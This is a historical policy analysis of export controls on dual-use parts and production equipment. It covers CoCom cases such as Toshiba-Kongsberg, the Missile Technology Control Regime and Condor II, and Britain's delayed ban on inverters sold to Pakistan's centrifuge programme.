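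The Soviet Union thus lacked a production machine in 1972, which it needed mainly to make bearings in volume. It could obtain both bearings and grinders, since the Swiss firm had reportedly sold it both. The American refusal of 1961 had held for eleven years, and officials still believed that the Soviet armed forces were short of precision bearings. That suggests that home production and Swiss supplies together were a poor substitute, though it doesn't show that any missile was delayed.

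### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious CoCom violation combined Japanese milling machines with Norwegian controllers. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organization linked to the KGB wanted the machines to cut large ship propellers. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine, half-owned by Toshiba, supplied four machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers up to 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a state-owned firm, provided the numerical controllers, which are the computers that guide the cutting, and software for designing and making propellers.

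The machines could move along nine axes at once. An axis is one independent direction in which the tool or the workpiece can move or turn. CoCom banned sales to the bloc of machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a two-axis model. Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controllers were for less sophisticated machinery, and labelled them "spare parts". Toshiba Machine later supplied four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

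Neither the mill nor the controller could do the job alone. Either firm could have stopped this deal by refusing, though the buyers might then have looked elsewhere. Each government checked only its own half of the system and relied on the seller's false description of it. The machines' size should have made them easy to catch, but it didn't help once officials in Tokyo had approved a false description.

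The buyers also needed know-how. Computer specialists set up the controllers in the Leningrad factory, and the deal included a five-year service agreement. In the Bucy ranking, this is processing equipment with know-how, a much more effective transfer than the machines alone. The Soviet shipbuilders therefore seem to have lacked the machines, the controllers, and the people to make them work together.

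Estimates of the damage vary so widely that they are of little use. King's College London reports claims that the sale made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and that it cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. The first two machines were in place by December 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, US authorities made conflicting statements about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. If it was before, the machines may have helped to produce quiet propellers in quantity, but they can't have caused the improvement.

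### Chip tools without a modern chip industry

The Soviet chip industry is a test of whether acquiring machines is enough. According to CIA analysts, whose report the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the Soviet bloc bought, smuggled and stole hundreds of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over more than ten years. The equipment covered all four stages of production: preparing wafers, making the masks that carry the circuit pattern, printing and processing the chips, and assembling and testing them. The analysts thought that the equipment, if combined, could meet all Soviet military needs for high-quality chips, or half of the country's total needs.

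Controls raised the price of this equipment more than they restricted the supply. In 1972 Nixon dropped US objections to other CoCom members selling Poland the technology to mass-produce integrated circuits. American visitors later saw US equipment in Polish plants that Washington had never licensed. According to the GAO, Polish officials told them that Poland could get any equipment it really wanted despite CoCom, though possibly at twice the price. The officials had reason to play down the embargo's effect, but the visitors had seen the unlicensed equipment themselves.

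In 1987 the panel behind the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* estimated that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology, with no sign that it was catching up. For a technology that doubles in performance every two years, as chips roughly did, a five-year lag means about 18% of the leader's performance, and a ten-year lag about 3%. A stolen production line that is modern when it arrives starts to become outdated right away. The panel suspected that reliance on outdated Western equipment was widening the gap, particularly in computing.

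The designers of the Ryad series, the Soviet bloc's main family of large computers, followed the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 machines, which removed many of the risks of development and saved much labour. A proven overall design is relatively easy to imitate, but dense chips are not. The National Academies panel judged that taking them apart was generally unproductive, because the finished chip doesn't reveal the process that made it. This supports the Bucy task force's claim about reverse engineering, but only for some goods.

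The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists problems that remained even when the bloc had the machines: poor installation, delayed maintenance, little feedback from users, disputes between ministries, and official fear that widespread computers would weaken control of information. It gives similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics. Some of these problems, such as late repairs, may reflect a lack of spare parts, but most are failures to learn from use and to spread knowledge from one factory to the next. According to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, the decisive question about any transfer is whether the receiving country can absorb the technology, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it.

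### The verdict of 1987

The National Academies panel had access to intelligence files and to the Farewell papers, Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained in 1981. The papers describe a collection effort that met more than 3,500 requests from 12 industrial ministries for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. In 1980 alone, the Soviet Union set aside the equivalent of well over $1 billion for it. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70% of what they targeted and acquired was under some form of Western export control. The panel took the spending as evidence that controls slowed the effort and raised its cost, but the 70% figure could equally count as evidence of how often controls failed. The panel added that espionage accounted for a large share of the successes, and that export controls do little to stop it.

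The panel agreed with Bucy about which goods to control. It thought the loss of a few ordinary items seldom mattered, but a few pieces of keystone equipment could give the Soviet Union "substantial leverage", because they produce quantities of other hardware. It thought most of the benefit of controls came from a narrow group of goods. These were mostly production and test equipment, such as tools for making dense chips and automated equipment for special metals and composites. The group also included very fast computers, which are finished machines, and aircraft components that could easily serve military purposes.

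The panel thought it impractical to control mass-market goods, whether components or finished machines. Its examples were certain personal computers and memory chips, which sold in such volume and through so many dealers that nobody could track them.

The controls burdened a much wider range of trade. The panel estimated that 40% of American exports of nonmilitary manufactured goods in 1985, worth about $62 billion, needed prior approval. Officials handled 122,606 licence applications that year. In a sample the panel examined, nine in ten individual applications were for sales to non-communist countries, and only about 13% concerned very sensitive goods.

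The panel also surveyed 170 American companies that made about 28% of US high-technology sales abroad. Over the previous year, 52% had lost sales mainly because of export controls, 26% had seen customers in non-communist countries turn down deals, and 38% had customers say they would prefer a non-US supplier. These percentages are probably too high, because companies that dislike controls have an incentive to blame them for lost orders. In a separate study of analytical instruments, the panel estimated the short-run loss at about 10% of US exports.

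Some of this damage came from controlling parts. The United States was the only country that required its allies' firms to seek permission before re-exporting their own equipment if it contained certain American components. Foreign builders could avoid the paperwork by buying components elsewhere, which some called "de-Americanization". Each switch cost the American supplier sales and weakened the control, because the foreign component maker that won the order became another possible source for the Soviet Union.

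The panel recommended a shorter list, common rules among the allies and free trade in dual-use goods between them. It conceded that a full comparison of costs and benefits was impossible because nobody had collected the data and many judgments about military value were matters of opinion.

### The case for wider controls

Some critics wanted controls on much more trade. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) describes their view that the West was slowly giving away its best assets and that even passive trade had strategic value for the Soviet bloc. Their best evidence came from CIA analysts, who argued that dual-use technology almost always went to Soviet military industry first, so promises of civilian use were worth little.

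Their most awkward example for the Bucy approach is a pair of huge floating drydocks, which the Soviet Union bought from the West for civilian use and then gave to its navy. They were the only docks in the Northern and Pacific fleets that could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers. Soviet shipyards could have built similar docks only after major alterations that would have interrupted weapons work. The drydocks transferred little know-how and weren't keystone equipment, but they kept warships in service. An official who asked what a drydock enables its owner to do might have flagged the sale, but one with orders to approve most product sales quickly probably would not have.

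The Kama River truck plant is a second example. Western firms supplied it with more than $1.5 billion of vehicle-making equipment, and by the early 1980s Soviet forces were using its trucks in Afghanistan. No single machine there was obviously critical, and the case for refusing the plant rests on its total contribution to Soviet industry. That argument is hard to limit, because almost any trade frees resources for an army. The National Academies panel pointed out that the same reasoning would justify an embargo on subsidized grain.

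Both camps could agree on one case, which involved know-how. In 1978 the US government licensed an American company to teach the Soviet Union how to make and apply protective coatings for engine parts. The Soviets already had the most sensitive compound and lacked only the method of formulating it, and they wouldn't accept the package without that method. Officials revoked the licences in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. By then, according to the GAO, the company had handed over all the technical data, so the government could stop only the related equipment, most of which hadn't been shipped.

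### Controls or central planning?

The size of the Soviet lag is better documented than its causes, but several pieces of evidence suggest that the planned economy was the main cause. The obstacles the CIA found in Soviet computing were mostly domestic. The lag was also smallest where Western controls were strictest. CoCom members sold the Soviet Union no weapons, yet the National Academies panel found that some fielded Soviet weapons were as modern as Western ones, because planners gave military work the best people and resources. If Western refusals to sell had been the main cause of the lag, military equipment should have lagged more than civilian goods. Spying also narrowed the military gap, so this comparison is imperfect. The panel doubted that even an influx of Western technology would reduce the Soviet lag much while the West kept innovating.

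There is also evidence that the controls had an effect. The CIA's analysts thought that Soviet microelectronics could not have reached the level it did without Western technology. If so, making imports more expensive, later and incomplete must have had some effect. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western computer controls in the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. Central planning probably accounts for most of the Soviet lag in civilian electronics. Controls probably added to it, chiefly by raising costs and withholding the newest production tools, but nobody has measured by how many years.

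A commentary in Asia Times (2022) attributes more to the controls, tracing Russia's present weakness in chips to the restrictions of the 1980s. But by its own account, CoCom ended in 1994, and nearly three decades later Mikron, the country's leading chipmaker, was still trying to develop technology more than 20 years old. The restrictions may have done lasting harm by depriving the industry of experience, but other problems probably also kept it so far behind for so long after they ended.

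China is the natural comparison because it was also a communist state with a planned economy but faced milder controls. Another Asia Times commentary argues that its greater access to technology helped it build a large industrial base while the Soviet Union fell behind. But China was also opening its economy to markets and foreign companies in those years, so the effect of better access can't be separated from the effect of a better system for using it.

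## What happened when missile suppliers controlled parts as well as missiles?

Unlike CoCom's criteria, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987, treats whole machines and parts differently. Its members almost never export complete long-range missiles or the largest subsystems, and they judge most smaller parts one sale at a time. The missile programmes of the following decades therefore give some evidence about which refusals hindered them.

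### Two categories

Members work from the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). The European Union was still using this version in late 2025, according to its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Ballistic missiles, space launchers and research rockets share a single entry. Category I also covers the largest subsystems that such a rocket or drone could use, and the factories for both. Everything else on the list is in Category II, which has 15 groups of items. These are mostly components, materials, and test and production equipment, but they include some complete rockets and drones.

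| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Finished equipment | Rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Rockets and drones with the range but not the payload; some spraying drones |
| Subsystems | Rocket stages, large motors and engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles, exhaust-steering systems, warhead-firing mechanisms | Smaller rocket stages and motors, jet engines, flight controls |
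| Components | Heat shields and electronics for re-entry vehicles | Motor cases, nozzles, gyroscopes, bearings |
| Materials | None | Propellants, graphite, special steels |
| Production equipment | Factories for the items above, and tools for the subsystems | Fibre-winding machines, propellant mixers, test stands |
| Know-how | Technology for the items above | Technology for most items above |

Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption" of refusal to Category I items. They rarely approve a sale, and only when the buyer's government gives binding promises and the seller's government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. The guidelines allow no exceptions for Category I factories "until further notice". The regime's strictest rule therefore applies to production, as the Bucy task force would have wanted.

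Members judge Category II exports case by case, considering factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes. But the presumption of refusal extends to any listed item if a government concludes that the buyer means to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities have warned them of such a use.

Under one clause, any system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I, unless the buyer could not remove or copy the item. A small rocket that can't carry 500 kg is therefore still in the strict category if its maker built it around a Category I motor. The clause also covers the case in the worked example, where the rival got controlled parts inside finished machines.

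The annex links parts to missiles with phrases of different breadth. A "specially designed" part must have no other function or use, a much narrower test than the American one. A part "designed or modified" for missiles may have other uses, like a titanium-coated pump that also handles corrosive liquids in industry. A part "usable in" a missile counts even if it was never designed or modified for one. The annex uses this broadest phrase for guidance sets and rocket engines, but uses "specially designed" for the forbidden factories. On a literal reading, a plant that could also make other products escapes the ban, although some machines in it may still need a Category II licence.

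Many parts also have legitimate uses in aircraft and satellites, so members judge these exports partly by quantity. A guidance set for a manned aircraft can drop to Category II if the buyer declares its use and orders a suitable number. Suppliers can export small jet engines inside manned aircraft, or as replacements "in quantities appropriate" for them. To judge an order for replacements, a licensing officer has to estimate how fast the buyer's aircraft wear out their engines.

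### Condor II

The best-documented programme that the regime confronted is Condor II, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. It began with a refusal to sell finished weapons. When Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, its only operational missiles were French Exocets. France imposed an embargo, and Argentina had to fight the whole war with five Exocets. According to NTI, such embargoes made a home-built missile seem more urgent. The air force dropped Condor I, which had a range of 150 km, in favour of a design that could carry a 500 kg payload more than 1,000 km.

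NTI also notes that Argentina could not build this missile alone, but at that point European firms were willing to supply almost every part. Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm of West Germany provided guidance systems and helped assemble the missile. The Italian firm SNIA-BPD supplied motors, Sagem of France worked on guidance and control, and MAN of West Germany made the launchers. More than 150 West European engineers took part. Iraq agreed to pay over three-quarters of the bill, more than $3 billion. By 1989 Argentina was shipping missile frames to Egypt, and by 1990 it had made five prototypes. This resembles the case in the worked example where suppliers refuse to sell whole machines but still sell the parts.

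After 1987 the suppliers' governments, including those of France, Italy and West Germany, were committed under the Missile Technology Control Regime to refusing major subsystems too. The firms had expected trouble and, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, had hidden their role since 1985 behind Consen, a consortium that worked through foreign subsidiaries. NTI writes only that the regime should "in theory" have broken up this network.

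A criminal case over a material did more visible damage to the Condor missile project. In 1988 US prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist in California, with conspiring to export missile materials. Helmy later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (about 200 kg) of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed the defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Owen Sirrs, whose book on Egypt's missiles NTI draws on, concludes that the indictment essentially broke up the Condor network. The fabric mattered less than what its discovery revealed, which supports the Office of Technology Assessment's point that a single purchase can expose a whole programme.

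Iraq's experience gives the clearest evidence about particular parts. According to *Badr-2000*, a Federation of American Scientists profile titled with Iraq's name for the missile, Iraq ordered 17 complete missiles in 1987 and soon realized that none would come. In 1989 it tried to finish the project alone by approaching the European contractors directly, and it obtained some more equipment. UN inspectors later found that Iraq had imported advanced machinery for making the first-stage motor but had completed no missiles. They believed it had acquired nothing for making guidance systems or launchers.

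Guidance was the weak point in Argentina as well. NTI reports that the prototypes still had major guidance and control problems when the project ended, and that the missile was never flight-tested. (FAS's *Missile Programs* mentions an Argentine press report of a test in 1989, but the Los Angeles Times also reported in 1993 that Condor had never flown.) An Argentine factory did, however, make the frames. At the other extreme, more than a dozen American firms supplied ordinary goods such as building materials and utilities for Iraq's plants.

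The parts controls can't be the only cause of this, because Argentina had trouble with guidance even though three European firms had been working on guidance and control for years. Money also ran out. Iraq withdrew in 1988 or 1989, depending on the account, while Argentine prices were rising by up to 40% a month. Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist who studies missile proliferation, estimated that carrying on alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, three times its arrears on foreign debt. In September 1989 the US government told President Carlos Menem that Argentina risked losing American credits if the project continued. Menem ended it, and Argentina sent most of the components to the United States for destruction.

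At most, the evidence shows that difficulties with subsystems kept the missile unfinished until debt and diplomacy ended the project. If a supplier had delivered a working guidance set in 1986, Menem might have inherited a tested weapon, which would have been harder to give up. Egypt, one of the partners, changed suppliers, and its missile efforts later succeeded with North Korean help, according to the Wisconsin Project.

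### Parts as a bargaining chip

In return for Argentina's cooperation, the United States signed a memorandum in February 1993 allowing it to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. Other countries struck similar deals, as the security scholar Aaron Karp explained in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* on the regime's 25th anniversary in 2012. Brazil joined the regime in 1995 after winning American technical help for its space launchers. South Korea joined in 2001 after receiving assurances that it could keep building smaller missiles and larger space rockets.

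Karp argues that Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine gave up their long-range missiles mainly because of a new norm against spreading missiles and the rewards of respectability, including easier trade in high technology. Karp rejects technical failure as the reason, since several of these countries went on to develop space launchers. If so, counting the years that a supplier's refusal added to a programme misses much of the effect. The supplier's offer to lift the refusal also mattered, as the theory of economic coercion would predict.

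Parts suit this kind of bargain much better than finished missiles. A government can hardly offer a country ballistic missiles as a reward for giving up ballistic missiles, but it can offer computers or help with a civilian rocket. Because members judge Category II exports case by case, they can make such offers without breaking their own rules.

Karp counted roughly a dozen countries considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s. By 2012 only Iran, North Korea and India were serious contenders, with Pakistan a possible fourth. Karp attributes much of this drop to the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states.

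### Where the missiles had already arrived

Parts controls could do less where finished missiles had already spread. By 1987, about a dozen countries owned Soviet Scuds. According to Karp, the negotiators had given up on containing the Scuds and wrote the rules to avoid the issue. Scud technology then became the regime's most difficult problem.

For a long time, analysts believed that North Korea had obtained Scuds through Egypt around 1980, copied them, and worked its way up to larger missiles. It seemed to be the textbook example of a poor, isolated country learning to build missiles from a few finished ones, contrary to the Bucy task force's view of reverse engineering. But in October 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine weapon, and later analysis traced even the country's Scuds and the medium-range Nodong to Russian supplies and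 technology. If the later view is right, North Korea had depended on a foreign source all along, and the controls failed in Russia, an MTCR member since 1995. The two accounts imply opposite conclusions about how much a country can learn from a sample, and Karp treats the question as unsettled.

US diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. These small parts sit in a rocket's exhaust and steer it by deflecting the gas. The annex puts complete steering systems of this type in Category I, but a vane is only one piece of one and is far easier to ship than a rocket.

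Specialists disagree about what the vanes show. Karp thinks they support the conclusion that Iran's missiles still rely on imported technology, despite their distinctive designs. The missile-defence expert Uzi Rubin argues that Iranian industry has advanced too far for export controls to stop it, so imports speed up its progress but don't determine it. A purchase can't settle the argument, because countries also import things they could make themselves more slowly or less well. A UN report that Karp cites found "conflicting views" on whether sanctions had affected the programme.

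The trade in complete missiles shrank more visibly than the trade in parts. West European firms were the worst offenders when the regime began, but they had stopped by 2012. China supplied M-11 missiles to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993, then seemed to withdraw from the market. Karp judged that neither China nor Russia still sold complete large missiles, though both might be exporting missile technology or failing to stop those who did. North Korea's exports fell sharply after the early 1990s, but Joshua Pollack, an analyst who studied public intelligence reports, attributed this mostly to a lack of buyers.

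According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, investigators from the EU-funded iTrace project documented the supply chains of components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons while working in Ukraine in 2025.

Parts controls depend on governments promptly telling each other which buyers they have refused, because a firm that can't buy a component in one country will try another. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 GAO finding that 65% of members were not reporting refusals on time, and adds that slow or missing reports remain a problem. A request for a complete ballistic missile would attract attention even without such reports.

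### What the comparative studies found

The case histories do not show what would have happened without the regime. Statistical studies try to estimate this. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose, though not proportionally, with the number of bordering states that already had them. It also rose when rivals had anti-aircraft missiles, because ballistic missiles could get through defences that would stop aircraft. The norms that arose from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not enough to offset the effect of neighbours with ballistic missiles.

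The result is useful mainly as a check on the case histories, which also suggest that demand matters more than supply. It is a limited measure of export controls because the regime existed for only 11 of the 31 years, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War, which came in the same period. The study also doesn't distinguish countries that bought missiles whole from those that assembled them from foreign parts, which is the difference at issue here.

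Other assessments differ mostly in how they judge success. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, judged that the regime could temporarily reduce a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but could not prevent their eventual development. Mistry proposed adding bans on flight tests, regional missile-free zones and offers of space services, all of which act on the buyer's motives or conduct instead of its supplies. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, likewise argued that the 1990s had shown the limits of controlling only supply, since most new missile activity lay outside the regime's reach. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, considered the whole world and concluded that governments had held back the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction to a remarkable degree, despite North Korea and Iran. Mistry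 and Spector can both be right if the regime deterred many weakly motivated states and only delayed a few determined ones.

### Cruise missiles and drones

The MTCR covers cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, under the same two categories as ballistic missiles, but the results have been very different. According to Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one non-state group had them by 2021. The 1987 count must leave out anti-ship weapons such as Argentina's Exocets. Alberque and Wright attribute part of the spread to enabling technologies that helped more countries overcome the old technical hurdles.

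The contrast between ballistic and cruise missiles is the closest thing in the missile record to a controlled comparison, because the rules and most of the suppliers were the same. Cruise missiles share much of their technology with ordinary aircraft and drones, and the annex exempts small jet engines exported as parts of manned aircraft. Few civilian products need a re-entry vehicle or a large solid-fuel motor. This fits the argument that refusing parts works best when they have no other market. But cruise missiles also had more buyers and less stigma. Karp points out that they have been a staple of warfare since the 1991 Gulf War, and that leading members of the regime helped make them respectable.

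Large drones have now strained the rules on finished equipment too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that from 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the rules for some drones, partly because American makers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. In 2020, without an agreed change, the United States began treating certain Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km per hour as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of manned fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) describes this as a unilateral reinterpretation. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a CSIS commentary, calls for more radical reform and argues that selling American missiles and drones to chosen partners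 is part of the solution to today's threats.

The partners have had little chance to settle the matter together. They held no plenary meeting in 2025 because they could not agree on a chair, according to the EEAS. Washington's 2018 proposal to them would have kept the existing controls on complete production facilities and on the technology for developing and producing complete systems. The United States wanted to sell more finished drones while still withholding the means to make them.

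## What happened when nuclear suppliers controlled centrifuge parts?

The missile regime put large subsystems under its strictest rule from the beginning. Nuclear suppliers first controlled whole plants and purpose-made equipment, and they had no common list of ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses until 1992. In the 1970s Pakistan bought such goods for a secret uranium enrichment plant. British government files show that officials noticed the purchases, argued about whether refusing a part would achieve anything, and took almost two years to change the rules.

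Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a plant needs a great many centrifuges. Inverters control the speed of the centrifuges' motors by supplying alternating current at an adjustable frequency. An inverter is a subsystem, but unlike a missile's guidance set, it has many uses in ordinary factories.

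### Lists that grew downwards

The Zangger Committee's first trigger list, published in 1974, covered nuclear materials, reactors, and plants and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. Because all members required international inspection, no member could win an order by waiving it. France, a leading seller of nuclear plants, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed outside the committee. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which included France, published its own trigger list in early 1978.

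Both lists left out goods that were useful for nuclear work but not made for it, which American officials called "gray area" items. Britain wanted the NSG to add them after its experience with Pakistan, but the members did not accept the idea for years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. In the 1980s suppliers specified which centrifuge components counted as "especially designed." This made it harder for exporters to claim ignorance, but general-purpose goods stayed off the lists.

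The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that members also promised to tell each other whenever they refused a licence for a listed item. Pakistan's buyers had faced neither obstacle in the 1970s.

### A part that nobody controlled

According to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of British files published by an online archive, Dutch officials noted in October 1975 that Pakistan had approached Emerson, an American company with a factory in Swindon, England, about buying inverters. Security officials from Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which enriched uranium together, discussed the approach. The Dutch and West Germans proposed no further action. The model was unclassified, inverters had many non-nuclear uses, and nobody yet treated Pakistan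 as a sensitive destination.

*The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) describes an enquiry for inverters that E. S. Harris, who ran Emerson's British subsidiary, had received by December 1976. The enquiry was worth £400,000 and came from TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy working for a government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Harris suspected the inverters were for centrifuges and told British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company that had bought similar ones from Emerson. Its staff agreed the inverters could have no other use.

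The government had no legal power to stop the sale, because inverters were not on the British control list. Officials expected a revision to add them within two or three months. Michael James, who handled the case at the Department of Energy, worried that the government would look "pretty silly" if the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill. The Foreign Office asked whether West Germany could stop the deal, since the buyer's agent was German. The West Germans took nine months to reply, then denied responsibility for the export.

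In January 1977 a British employee at the joint enrichment plant in the Netherlands reported that Pakistan had asked for uranium in the chemical form that centrifuges use, and had bought many specialized valves from a Swiss firm. That October, analysts at the Ministry of Defence concluded that the inverters could only be for enrichment. They thought the whole order could run enough centrifuges to enrich uranium for ten or more nuclear weapons a year, and they advised stopping the export "if at all possible". Their advice came too late, and the inverters went to Rawalpindi.

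Craig attributes the sale of the inverters to gaps in the trigger list, fear of harming British companies or causing embarrassment, and the difficulty of being certain what the inverters were for. Popular histories instead blame incompetence or conspiracy. Uncertainty about purpose arises mainly with parts. Inverters could have been meant for a paper mill, but the purpose of a complete centrifuge plant would have been clear.

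### The second order

In March 1978 Harris reported another enquiry for inverters, worth £2 million, from Weargate, a purchasing agent for the Pakistani government. The Pakistanis said the inverters were for a textile mill. Kit Burdess, the nuclear specialist at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the factory and pointed out that it had no means of spinning cloth. But he doubted that Britain should stop the sale, because a refusal might only teach the Pakistanis to hide their purchases better.

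British diplomats asked Washington whether the trigger list covered inverters. In a State Department memo, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Locke (1978) conceded that they might fall within the list's spirit "if not the letter", but wrote that the department had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges. According to the British note attached to the memo, Emerson was competing for the order with an American firm and a West German one.

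By July 1978 Britain controlled exports of equipment "specially designed" for centrifuges, as Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told the Labour MP Frank Allaun. That wording didn't cover inverters, which have many industrial uses, so the government eventually had to specify them directly. From 9 November 1978, any inverter within a certain range of electrical output needed an export licence, whatever its purpose and destination, according to *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Ministers had already decided to refuse a licence for Pakistan.

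Before making that decision, British officials considered asking Pakistan for a written promise to use the inverters peacefully. David Hannay, head of the Foreign Office's energy department, advised against it. He expected Pakistan to give the promise, and Britain would then have to approve the sale or openly accuse Pakistan of lying.

### Was a ban worth having?

*Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) contains the case against a ban. Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, engineers trained to run and repair them, and thorough information about their design. It could give that information to an ordinary electronics manufacturer, or build inverters itself from bought components. It could also use an older type of rotating generator that electrical firms worldwide made. Emerson's personnel manager told the Guardian that there was "nothing magic about it" and that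 Swindon should have the business rather than anyone else.

According to *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), British officials who supported a ban expected Pakistan to need significantly longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them. In *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), the Foreign Office accepted that Pakistan had the technology to make them and that delay might be the best result a ban could achieve. Supporters and opponents therefore both expected a delay but disagreed about whether it would be long enough to matter.

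The first sale had reduced the delay Britain could hope to cause by refusing the second, because it had given the Pakistanis samples, manuals and practice in maintenance. The Bucy task force thought that buyers gained this kind of know-how from products sold with detailed instructions. If Britain had controlled inverters in early 1977, as officials had expected to, Pakistan would have had to copy a device it had never used. But TEAM could have placed the first order with another European manufacturer, as James pointed out at the time.

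A ban was also cheap. David Owen, the foreign secretary, accepted that British exporters would bear the burden, which Craig estimates at a few million pounds if Emerson's case was typical. In the same months, Owen pressed ahead with selling Jaguar strike aircraft to India, a deal worth about £1 billion, although American officials warned that it would make Pakistan want a bomb even more. A government in economic trouble will find it much easier to refuse to export a part than to give up an aircraft sale.

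### How much time the ban gained

Allaun told Parliament in 1979 that a third of the second order had reached Pakistan before the ban and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. The trade minister who replied neither confirmed nor denied this. According to *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023), the previous government had described an August 1978 shipment as a common industrial power supply unrelated to the contract. A news report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) puts the order at 12 inverters for £1.25 million. If that figure and Allaun's are both right, four inverters reached Pakistan before the ban and eight were still in the factory.

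The ban would have been pointless if another country had taken over the order, so from late October 1978 British diplomats asked other governments to control inverters too. The Department of Industry drew up a long list of possible suppliers that included Brazil, China, Israel and the Soviet Union. American officials decided not to approach Israel, South Korea or Taiwan yet, fearing that one of them would refuse or tell Pakistan. Britain did not approach the Soviet Union because it doubted Moscow's motives.

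Most of the answers were friendly, but many governments lacked the means to act. Japan had no power to control inverters, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). The British suspected that Sweden wanted more specific information first. West German officials called their controls more than adequate, though Pakistan had already bought significant amounts of dual-use equipment there. American diplomats had to protest several times before West Germany stopped exporting inverters.

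In 1979 the British government extended its licensing requirement from inverters to their parts, components and sub-assemblies, as Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) records. This closed the route that opponents of the ban had described, in which Pakistan bought British components and assembled inverters at home. The order did not cover components from other countries.

In 1980 Emerson reported another possible Pakistani order for inverters. According to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023), the firm was willing to fill it but knew the sale might look bad, and officials discussed amending the rules again while noting the difficulties. Pakistan had owned imported inverters for about three years by then, but it still seemed to want ready-made ones. This suggests that making them at home was slower, worse or more expensive than critics of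 the ban had implied, though a buyer may also import what it could make itself.

The only figure for the time gained comes from Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who reported in 1981 that tighter export controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years. By then the United States had sent about 300 diplomatic protests and warnings (demarches) to governments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. The aim was to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers by forcing it to make things itself. The successes Williamson listed included the refusal of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and bellows from France, although 1,000 bellows had already got through.

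There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Williamson's agency helped run the campaign he was judging, and the two years cover every item the campaign tried to stop, with no separate figure for inverters. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that the best efforts so far had not been enough, and that Pakistan might still acquire the main missing components for a significant enrichment plant.

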